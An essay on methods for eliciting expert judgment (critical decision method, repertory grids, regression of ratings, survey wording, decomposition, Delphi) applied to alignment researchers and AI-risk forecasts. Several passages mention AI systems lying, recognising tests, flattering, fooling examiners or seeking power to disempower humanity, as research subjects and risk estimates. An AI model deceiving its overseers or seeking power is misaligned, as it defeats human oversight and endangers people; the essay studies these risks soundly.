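Cognitive task analysis is a family of semi-structured interview techniques for finding the cues and context behind skilled judgments. The best known is the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and colleagues developed while studying how fire commanders make decisions. Klein and MacGregor explain that routine work is too automatic to ask about and entirely new work doesn't draw on expertise. They look for something in between, a real and unusual incident in which experience made the difference. The interview has five steps:

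1. The expert chooses an incident, ideally from the last three months. Mistakes are welcome.
2. The expert tells the whole story with as few interruptions as possible.
3. Together they draw a timeline of what happened and what the expert knew at each point.
4. They go through it again, and the interviewer asks what the expert noticed and when their understanding of the situation changed.
5. At each point where someone could have acted differently, the interviewer asks about the options, what a less experienced person would have done, what information was missing and what would have changed the choice.

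The interviewer also asks whether anything resembled an earlier case. One fire commander ordered a crowd to move back because he remembered a billboard that crashed into the street after its supports burned away. He might not have thought of the billboard if someone had asked him for general principles of crowd control.

Fire commanders seldom compared options. They recognised a type of situation, thought of the usual response, and often imagined carrying it out. If it wouldn't work, they changed it or considered the next one. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making. In the fifth step, Klein and MacGregor ask about the advantages and disadvantages of each option. An expert who considered only one option may make up a comparison to satisfy the interviewer, so the interviewer should first ask whether the others came to mind at the time.

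*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in newborn babies before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't say how. When researchers went back over specific cases with the nurses, they found a range of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme.

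Such training seems to work in other fields too. A meta-analysis found that instruction based on cognitive task analysis outperformed instruction whose content was chosen in other ways by 0.87 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the average trainee would score higher than about 81% of the comparison group. The meta-analysis covered relatively few studies, and the effect varied a lot with the method and the setting. It shows that these interviews produce something worth teaching, but not that they uncover the real causes of an expert's decisions.

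### An abandoned project

Suppose a researcher spent six months building a lie detector for language models, then gave it up. The detector was a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is stating something it represents as false. When a colleague asks why she stopped, she says that probes won't scale.

In August, an interviewer asks a researcher to tell the story of her probe project from the beginning. She says the probe worked on a small model and did worse on a large one, so she stopped. They then draw a timeline from her messages and lab notes, and it doesn't fit her story very well. Accuracy fell from 94% to 81% on 2 May, but she kept improving the probe until 6 June, five weeks later.

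The interviewer asks what the researcher was looking at in the first days of June. She had been reading the probe's mistakes one at a time and had noticed that many were true sentences with odd wording. This led her from asking how to raise the probe's accuracy to wondering whether it had ever detected lies at all. The interviewer then asks whether this reminded her of anything. She describes losing a year of her doctorate to a classifier that seemed to recognise sarcasm but had learned to count exclamation marks.

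The researcher hadn't considered any alternative to stopping. She thinks a new student would have built a cleaner data set and carried on. She would still have stopped once she saw the odd sentences, even if accuracy on the large model had stayed at 94%, but she would have continued if somebody had given her a clean data set.

She distrusts a detector that could have succeeded by a shortcut, and she expects ruling out the shortcut to take longer than it is worth. Her reason now looks quite different from "probes won't scale". A colleague can test whether the probe responded to odd wording, and can question whether one bad year with sarcasm is a good guide to how long ruling out the shortcut would take.

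Some parts of this account deserve more trust than others. The dates come from records, which researchers who work on computers usually have plenty of. Her memory of reading the mistakes is two months old. Klein and MacGregor would accept that, since they found that people remembered vivid incidents well even after a year or more, but Ericsson and Simon would have wanted to ask her on the spot. Her answers about the clean data set and the 94% are guesses about herself, which, on Ericsson and Simon's account, she could not have drawn from memory. They may still describe how she would decide today, and the interviewer can check them against her next project.

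### Comparing things three at a time

Some judgments don't come from any one decision. A researcher may have a settled sense of which research agendas belong together without remembering how it formed. The repertory grid is a way to find the distinctions behind such an impression:

1. The interviewer and the expert list the items to compare, such as ten research agendas.
2. The interviewer picks three and asks how two of them are alike and how the third differs.
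3. The answer becomes a scale with two ends, called a construct.
4. The interviewer repeats this with other sets of three until few new constructs appear.
5. The expert rates every item on every construct, and the interviewer looks for items and constructs with similar patterns of ratings.

A researcher comparing interpretability, debate between AI systems and black-box evaluations might say that the first two could still reveal something if the model was trying to fool its examiners, but that black-box evaluations could not. The researcher then rates the other seven agendas on how well they would work on such a model. If those ratings closely match the researcher's ratings of how promising the agendas are, resistance to deception may be a large part of what "promising" means to this person, even if they never mentioned deception when the interviewer asked directly about priorities.

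Ten agendas make 120 possible sets of three, so the interviewer has to choose which ones to show, and the choice affects which distinctions come up. The format also leads people to give neat opposites. Klein and MacGregor give the example of someone who would pair "ambiguous" with "unambiguous" when the contrast they have in mind is "things I understand". They regard interpreting a finished grid as more of an art than a technique, so it is safer to ask the expert about the patterns.

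### Working out the weights from ratings

In judgment modelling, the interviewer writes descriptions of cases that vary in a few known features, and the expert rates them without having to explain anything. A regression then finds the feature weights that best reproduce the ratings. The interviewer separately asks the expert how much each feature matters and compares those stated weights with the ones from the regression.

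Suppose the researcher who abandoned the probe reads descriptions of ten projects and rates each project from 0 to 10. The descriptions include whether the method would work on far stronger models, whether the first result would arrive within three months, and whether the project uses techniques she already knows. She says she would divide 100 points of importance into 60 for scaling, 30 for speed and 10 for familiarity.

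| Project | Scales | Quick | Familiar | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Study of how office staff supervise today's chatbots | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B. Mathematical theory of when an AI accepts shutdown | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C. Keyword filter for dangerous requests | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| D. Hand-labelled map of one small model's neurons | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| E. Debate experiments between two models | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
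| F. Automated tool for reading any model's internals | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| G. Probe for whether a current model recognises a test | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| H. Test of whether probes carry over to stronger models | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| I. Formal proofs that AI-written code is safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| J. Probe for flattery in a current model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that make the squared differences between actual and predicted ratings as small as possible in total. Here it gives

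$$\text{rating} = 2 + 1 \times \text{scales} + 4 \times \text{quick} + 2 \times \text{familiar}$$

The equation accounts for 87% of the variance in her ratings. Scaled to total 100, the weights are about 14 for scaling, 57 for speed and 29 for familiarity, almost the reverse of what she said. The raw ratings also show the contradiction. Her stated weights would give B and I 60 points each and G and J 40 each, but she gave G and J an average of 8 and B and I an average of 3.

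Ten ratings are too few to estimate three weights precisely, and each weight has a standard error of about 0.76. The gap between the weights for speed and scaling is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real, but the gap between familiarity and scaling is only about as large as its standard error and could easily be due to chance. An organiser would want several times as many cases before telling the researcher that she favours familiar methods.

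The mismatch may also have an innocent explanation. She may doubt a description that promises a method will scale, since nobody could know that in advance, and so give the promise little weight. She may value quick projects because they show sooner whether a method scales. If she thought the question was which project she herself should do, familiarity is a good reason to choose one. Klein and MacGregor warn that a regression can predict someone's judgments well without resembling the thinking that produced them. The mismatch therefore justifies interviewing her again, but not accusing her of hiding her motives.

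Professionals in other fields also misjudge how they weigh information. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a review of studies in which professionals, mainly clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, stated how much they relied on each piece of information. Every study that compared these stated weights with weights fitted to their actual judgments found serious discrepancies, though almost all found some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that even this agreement arose because the professionals remembered what their training had told them to consider. Alignment researchers have no comparable textbook rules, so their stated weights may be even less accurate.

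A model fitted to a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person. In a 1970 study by Goldberg that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians used personality-test scores to judge whether 861 patients, who had been diagnosed independently, were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a regression to each clinician's judgments, using the test's 11 scales, and applied it to new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The only plausible explanation, according to Kahneman and Klein, is that people are inconsistent, whereas a formula always gives the same answer for the same scores. A later meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth supported both the result and this explanation.

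For example, Projects B and I have the same three features, but the researcher gave one a 4 and the other a 2, while the model gives both a 3. The model's scores are an improvement if hers differed because of a passing mood, but they lose information if she knows something about formal proofs that the three features don't capture. Goldberg could tell which explanation was more common because he had the patients' diagnoses. Nobody has an equivalent record of the actual value of alignment projects, so a model of an alignment researcher can reveal inconsistency but can't show that removing it improves the judgments.

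### When a hunch deserves trust

All these methods can recover a judgment faithfully without showing whether it is good. Daniel Kahneman and Klein, who had spent much of their careers documenting the errors and successes of intuition respectively, expected to disagree when they wrote their joint article, but they settled on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain cues that reliably indicate what is going on, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions like these.

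The nurses met both conditions. Stock pickers fail the first because prices already reflect useful public information. The political experts in a long study by Philip Tetlock also failed it, and their long-range forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Confidence doesn't show who meets the conditions. Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel sure when their information fits together well, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. For example, a researcher may feel very sure of an argument after hearing it from five friends.

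The same person can have good intuitions about one task and poor ones about another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. An auditor, for example, may be excellent at checking accounts receivable but bad at spotting fraud. An alignment researcher who has trained hundreds of models, and learned within days how each run went, has had a fair chance to learn to sense when a data set contains a shortcut. But the same researcher may have seen only a handful of research agendas succeed or fail, over years, on models that are now obsolete. An interviewer who hears "this won't work" should ask how many similar cases the researcher has followed to the end.

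The closest precedent comes from software work. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* describes using the critical decision method with programmers who were experts at debugging complex systems. The method should transfer well to decisions about experiments, which also leave records and often produce results quickly. It is harder to apply to choices between research agendas. A researcher makes few of these choices, so there are few incidents to discuss, and may have forgotten the reasons for them by the time the outcome is known.

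Some feedback is also misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician whose hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid kept proving right. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected the patients himself. Something similar but milder could happen with influential researchers. If a famous researcher's doubts persuade students and funders to abandon an agenda, it will produce little, and the doubts will look justified whether or not the agenda was any good.

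## How wording and definitions change the number an expert gives

Alignment researchers often state their fears publicly in forms that are hard to compare. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, sees at least a 10% chance of human extinction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives "about a 50% chance we all die". These statements don't show that Geoffrey Irving is the most worried of the three, because Christiano's phrase contains no number, Nanda's number is a minimum, and neither Nanda nor Irving gave a date.

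Replacing words with numbers solves part of the problem. Mandel and Irwin (2023) tested how well 1,202 people's readings of probabilities matched an official scheme that gives each phrase a numerical range. People did better with numbers, or with words and numbers together, than with words alone, and were less prone to the "fifty-fifty blip", in which people say 50% when they mean they have no idea. An interviewer who hears "50%" should therefore ask whether the expert would be surprised by 30% or 70%.

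### From an opinion to a question

An organiser who wants comparable numbers has to do most of the work before asking for one:

1. Name the event.
2. Give a date by which it must happen.
3. State any conditions, such as what governments do in the meantime.
4. Say who will decide whether it happened, and from what evidence. This is the resolution rule.
5. Ask for the probability.

"Is AI an existential risk?" leaves all of this open. Here is one way to rewrite it:

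> Will at least 10% of the people alive on 1 January 2027 die before 1 January 2047 because of actions by AI systems that no person intended? Assume that governments do not stop companies from training more capable systems. If they do, the question is void. Five judges, named today, will decide by majority vote, using death statistics and official inquiries.

Two people could still disagree about a borderline case, but they would usually resolve this question the same way. It uses a 10% threshold rather than extinction because nobody would be left to resolve the question if humanity went extinct.

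The rewritten question leaves out a lot, including a takeover that most people survive, a terrorist who uses AI to make a virus, and anything that happens in 2050. Two dangers that McLean's interviewees raised, a collapse of trust in institutions and a permanent concentration of power, would count only if they killed hundreds of millions of people. Irving's 50% can't be used as an answer to the new question, which covers disasters far short of extinction but excludes any that happen after its cutoff date. Irving's answer to it could be higher or lower. An organiser who cares about all these outcomes needs several questions.

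AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked about a broader event, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is closer to what people worry about, but AI Impacts acknowledges in its methods *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of the probability refers to literal extinction.

Questions are easier to word precisely when they ask about a measurement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, on a benchmark run by the evaluation group METR. The median expert gave 2030, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with an unusually accurate record in scored forecasting tournaments) gave 2028. Since everyone had the same event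 in mind, the two-year gap probably reflects a real difference of opinion. But METR added a stronger model to the benchmark on 8 May 2026, near the end of the survey, so late respondents could have had information that earlier ones didn't.

A resolution rule can also change what the number means. The same institute asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The institute's report first gave this as the probability of rapid progress, but an expert who was certain that progress would be slow might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The comments on *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute restored the original wording after criticism.

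### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts tests the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those it contacted (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Most were not alignment researchers. Only 10.3% said they had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety.

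The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The first group reached a 50% chance at 17 years and the second group at 34. AI Impacts doesn't know which version is more accurate, so its widely quoted combined forecast of 2047 gives them equal weight.

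Part of that forecast comes from the statistical analysis. Suppose a respondent gives 10% within 10 years, 25% within 20 and 45% within 50, but never says when the probability reaches 50%. The analysts fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the three points, read off the missing date, and average everyone's curves. Adamczewski points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment calls (*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, 2024). In the version that asks for years, the respondent at least states the 50% date directly.

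Some evidence favours asking for the value at a given probability. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) asked 1,147 people recruited online to forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. Participants either spread 100% over ranges of values, or named the values they thought the quantity had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. Among people who forecast in both the first and last rounds, accuracy scores in the two rounds correlated at 0.58 when they named values, but only 0.26 when they gave probabilities. Naming values thus seems better for identifying good forecasters. This doesn't show that the forecasts themselves are better, and the two formats used different scoring rules. Some people also gave impossible answers, such as a lower value for 75% than for 50%.

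### Asking about tasks or occupations

AI Impacts found an even larger gap when it asked about jobs. "Full automation of labor" means that for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Since occupations consist of tasks, full automation should arrive at about the same time as machines that can do every task. In 2023, 1,714 respondents answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. The table gives the years in which the combined forecasts reached 50%. The 2016 figures come from *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

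| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Respondents probably didn't expect humanity to have AI that does everything better and then leave it unused for generations, a possibility the blogger thezvi raised in *AI Impacts Survey*. The questions were assigned at random, and few people would have noticed the conflict. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap between the answers to the task and occupation questions. The task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupation question didn't. Before the occupation question, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, then tried to think of a job that machines would take over very late.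 Some may also have estimated when companies would adopt the machines, despite an instruction to consider only feasibility. These explanations suggest different remedies, and AI Impacts would have to vary one feature at a time to choose between them.

Changing a definition sometimes barely changes the forecast, even when it should. For a 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) defined human-level machine intelligence as beating the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. That is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply, yet the median forecast was 2060, according to Field, almost the same as the 2016 and 2022 answers for the higher bar. The samples and dates differ, so the comparison is loose, but respondents may have been answering from a general impression of when "human-level AI" would arrive, regardless of the definition they were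 given.

The 2023 forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. AI Impacts has since published its 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts repeats almost identical questions, so the change in forecasts over time is easier to interpret than any single date.

### Small probabilities and anchors

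Wording affected the extinction question less. In 2023, 1,321 respondents gave the probability that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and their median was 5%. Another 661 answered the same question about "human inability to control" advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The means were 16.2% and 19.4%, a difference about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Respondents may have given higher numbers because extinction is easier to imagine when the question describes a mechanism. The doubling of the median overstates the difference, because people favour round numbers and a small shift of opinion can move a median from 5% straight to 10%.

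A third version, which added "within the next 100 years", also had a median of 5%. Adding a time limit should lower the probability unless respondents think almost all the danger falls within that period, as some of them may well think.

Anchoring is the tendency for a person's estimate to move toward a number they have just seen. In a well-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune before asking people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65. A related effect may be very strong for small risks. In a 2023 study described by Grace and colleagues, Karger and colleagues told some college graduates the odds of a few rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for risks in the form "1 in X". Their estimates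 of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who got the ordinary question.

Critics conclude that someone who answers 5% in a survey could believe the risk is tiny. AI Impacts replies that a person who believes in a risk of 0.0001% and wants a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. People who have thought a lot about advanced AI also give similar or somewhat higher numbers, although they have had more chances to compare its risk with others. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be weaker among experts, who mostly had settled views. The reply about whole numbers is convincing on rounding, but it doesn't show which format produces better estimates. The experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, so it can't show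 which mattered more.

The answer ranges offered in a survey can also anchor responses. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) adapted the AI Impacts question for the audience of a talk at Harvard. They offered seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", with 40–60% in the middle. Someone who put the risk at one in a million and someone who put it at 4% would both choose the lowest range, while someone unsure might take the middle one as the normal answer. The median before the talk was in the 40–60% range. It is unclear how much the choice of ranges contributed to this, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only ten of the 89 people in the analysis called themselves experts.

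### If development continues

Kestin and Soares also told their audience to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". This turned an unconditional estimate into a conditional one. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that companies will proceed unimpeded, a 30% risk of catastrophe if they do, and a 5% risk if governments step in. The unconditional risk is

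$$0.6 \times 0.30 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.20$$

The expert can honestly say either 30% or 20%, depending on the question, so a reader who compares the two figures would mistake one opinion for a disagreement. Conditional figures can also be useful. A government deciding whether to intervene needs to know the risks with and without intervention, but the unconditional figure already includes a guess about what the government will decide.

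Respondents don't always handle conditions consistently. AI Impacts also told people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. On average, respondents gave 9% to outcomes as bad as extinction. When asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, without that assumption, they averaged 16.2%. The first figure was probably lower because respondents had to leave room for good outcomes. One would expect the assumption itself to raise the figure, since the most powerful systems are presumably the most dangerous.

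### Breaking a risk into steps

An expert may find "How likely is an AI catastrophe?" too big to answer but have firm opinions about its parts. Decomposition divides the event into steps that must all happen, and the expert estimates each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

$$P(A_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_n) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \dots \times P(A_n \mid A_1, \dots, A_{n-1})$$

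Multiplying six steps at 80% each gives $0.8^6 \approx 26\%$. The product is sensitive to small changes in each step, rising to 53% if each is 90% and falling to 12% if each is 70%.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first released in 2021, splits the risk by 2070 into six steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave 65% that people could build AI systems that plan and act strategically, 80% that they would have strong incentives to do so, 40% that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to use, 65% that some misaligned systems would seek power in high-impact ways, 40% that this would permanently disempower humanity, and 95% that this would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about 5%. Someone who would raise both 40% steps to 60% would get 12%, and would know which steps they disagree with Carlsmith about. Carlsmith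 later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) similarly describes breaking the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims, each with its own probability. Some follow logically from the evidence, but others need a forecast. For example, the claim that the developer will take the system offline within a day of the safety claim becoming false depends on whether its executives would accept the consequences.

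Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that such chains bias the answer downward, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People tend to estimate each step as things look today, without imagining a world in which the earlier steps have already happened. If companies have built dangerous systems and those systems have begun to seek power, things have gone worse than the expert expected, and the remaining steps may be much more likely than they seem now. If the first step has an 80% chance and each later one has a 95% chance once the previous steps have occurred, the answer is 62% rather than 26%. People are also reluctant to give probabilities as high as 95% or 99%, and saying 80% instead lowers the product. A chain also describes only one route to disaster. If a second, independent route also had a 26% chance, the total risk would be 46%.

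Defenders of decomposition can reply that all of these are errors in using the method, and that an organiser can check for them. The organiser can ask about the last step first, vividly describing the world where it would arise, and add up the probabilities of several routes. The result also depends on which outcome is divided into steps. If safety requires six things to go right and each has an 80% chance, multiplying gives a 26% chance of safety and so a 74% risk of disaster. People who answer without steps also make mistakes in the other direction, like the respondents who thought losing control was a more likely cause of extinction than AI advances in general.

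The objection is strong enough that nobody should report a product of six numbers without checking it against the expert's direct answer. If an expert says 40% directly but the steps multiply to 5%, the interviewer shows them both figures and asks which they would give up. The answer often matters more than either number because it may reveal a route to the outcome that the steps left out.

### Practising with known answers

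Experts can be overconfident even when the question is clear. In an early study, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges they were 98% sure contained an unknown quantity, and the true value fell outside the range more than 40% of the time. A researcher who gives the years by which they see a 10% and a 90% chance of human-level AI may likewise give a range that is much too narrow.

Calibration training tries to correct this with questions whose answers the trainer knows. Trainees answer, say how sure they are, and then see how often they were right when they said 70%, 80% or 90%. Some trainers add an imaginary bet. Trainees who claim to be 90% sure choose between winning a prize if they are right and spinning a wheel that gives them a 90% chance of the same prize. If they prefer the wheel, they are less than 90% sure.

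Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested whether feedback improves calibration in *Training for Calibration* (1980). Participants improved considerably, with almost all of the gain coming after the first round of feedback. The skill carried over only modestly to some related tasks, and not at all to two others. In later forecasting tournaments, Chang and colleagues found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores on geopolitical questions by 6–11% over a control group in each of four years (*Developing Expert Political Judgment*, 2016). The training also covered other skills, such as finding useful comparison cases, so it isn't clear which part helped.

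Neither study involved alignment researchers. An improvement of 10% would lower a Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.19, which is enough to justify an hour of training, but it wouldn't remove a 17-year gap between the answers to two versions of a question. Training also helps least with very small probabilities, and checking those takes far too many questions, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's example of imagined forecasters.

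### Asking what the respondent meant

The easiest remedy for a misunderstood question is to listen to people answer it. AI Impacts has test respondents take its survey while saying aloud what they think each question means. This uses the think-aloud method to test the questions rather than to learn the expert's reasons.

Similarly, Anthropic followed up on answers to a survey of its own staff. The company has to judge whether a new model could replace an entry-level researcher, because a yes would bring stricter safety requirements. According to the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees. Five at first answered that the model could already do this, or probably could after three months of work on the tools around it. Some of the five had also given answers that conflicted with this, such as doubting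 that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. When Anthropic contacted them, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and the published result was zero out of 16.

The conversations evidently cleared up misunderstandings. But Anthropic describes following up only with the five who said yes, which could lower the count but not raise it. Some of the other eleven could have set too high a threshold. The five were also talking to their employer about an answer that would have been inconvenient for it. A fairer check would also question some of the people who said no, and would use an interviewer who didn't know which result the company preferred.

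In April 2026, one of 18 employees thought Claude Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would lower these numbers again, but didn't hold one. These answers are therefore comparable with the other model's original five out of 16, not with the zero after clarification.

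## Estimates in rounds with Delphi and the IDEA protocol

A follow-up conversation can correct one person's misreading, but it doesn't let experts learn from each other. A group meeting does, but someone senior or confident speaks first, and the others agree or keep quiet. The Delphi method is meant to let experts exchange information without this pressure. They give anonymous estimates in rounds, and between rounds the organiser sends everyone a summary of the group's answers and reasons.

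Suppose an organiser asks five alignment researchers how likely it is that a government will order an AI company to stop a training run before 2030.

1. Each researcher privately sends a probability and a short reason. The answers are 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 60%.
2. The organiser returns the median (15%), the range and the reasons, without names.
3. Each researcher can revise. The organiser usually asks anyone who stays far from the middle to explain why.
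4. The organiser repeats the second and third steps until a stopping rule applies.
5. The median or mean of the last round becomes the group's answer.

Panellists don't learn who gave which answer, so they can't tell a famous professor's estimate from a doctoral student's. Some organisers fix the number of rounds in advance. Others stop when the answers barely change between rounds, or when a set share of them fall within a narrow range. The last rule is the riskiest. An organiser who keeps asking until people agree will probably get agreement eventually, if only because dissenters tire of explaining themselves.

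Delphi comes from the RAND Corporation, which did much of its early work for the US Air Force. In an experiment from the early 1950s, which RAND kept secret for about a decade, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to estimate, from a Soviet planner's point of view, how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ran from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, and some corrections by the organisers, the highest answer was about twice the lowest, but nobody ever found out whether the experts were right.

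### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose the five researchers read one another's reasons and now answer 10%, 12%, 15%, 20% and 25%. The range has shrunk from 55 points to 15, the median is still 15%, and the mean has fallen from 26% to about 16%. The mean's Brier score will be worse than before if the event happens (0.70 instead of 0.55) and better if it doesn't (0.03 instead of 0.07). We can't tell from the convergence alone which to expect.

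Feedback makes a group more accurate when the people who know least change their estimates the most. That is plausible if people who know little tend to realize it. But the researcher who said 60% may have spoken to the officials drafting such an order, and may have moved toward the others' estimates because four colleagues disagreed, in which case the panel would have lost its best information.

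*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), by the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright, reviews experiments on Delphi. Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of individual answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies and lost in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures.

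These counts favour Delphi, but they give a small study as much weight as a large one and don't show how big the gains were. Many of the experiments used students, who answered general-knowledge questions and saw only summary statistics from the rest of the group. Experts have more to teach each other, which should help Delphi, but they also have reputations and settled opinions, which may make them less willing to change their estimates.

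### The MIT-led panel

A team led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland ran a three-round Delphi on AI risk in September, October and November 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom (79%) completed all three rounds. The panel judged 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals.

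Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team emailed people from its own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, advertised through professional networks and let anyone volunteer. Of the 826 people it invited by email or through nominations, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Many participants became co-authors of the paper, which may have encouraged them to stay until the third round.

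The panelists were AI risk experts in the broad sense. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, lists risk managers from financial firms, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, government policymakers and university professors. Of the 227 people whose type of employer the paper reports, 102 worked at universities and nine at frontier AI companies. The paper doesn't give the number of alignment researchers. The nearest figure is the 125 people who said they had expertise in AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, but that group could include people who don't do alignment research, such as lawyers who write about the danger.

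Except for a question about their top concerns, participants rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in. The average participant claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks, calculated from the paper's figures. For individual risks, the number of self-described experts ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency in AI systems. This rule kept people from guessing about subjects they had never studied. But it also meant that each risk was rated by people who chose to work on it, often because it worried them, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the ratings.

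For each risk, participants spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm between late 2025 and late 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Damage to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | None, but serious injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
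| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

Someone who expects a loss of $50 billion can't assign it to any level. The gap appeared after a trial run with six experts, who pointed out that the original threshold for a financial catastrophe, $10 billion, was too low. Cybercrime already costs more than that every year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion but didn't raise the top of the level below. The kinds of harm are also hard to equate. The example of an infrastructure catastrophe is several countries without power, which could be over in a day, whereas a permanent global dictatorship could last for centuries.

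### Eighteen risks above 10%

Participants answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks in the first scenario and for five in the second. Even with mitigations, it was at least 5% for all 24. The table shows some of the highest averages.

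| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Race between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

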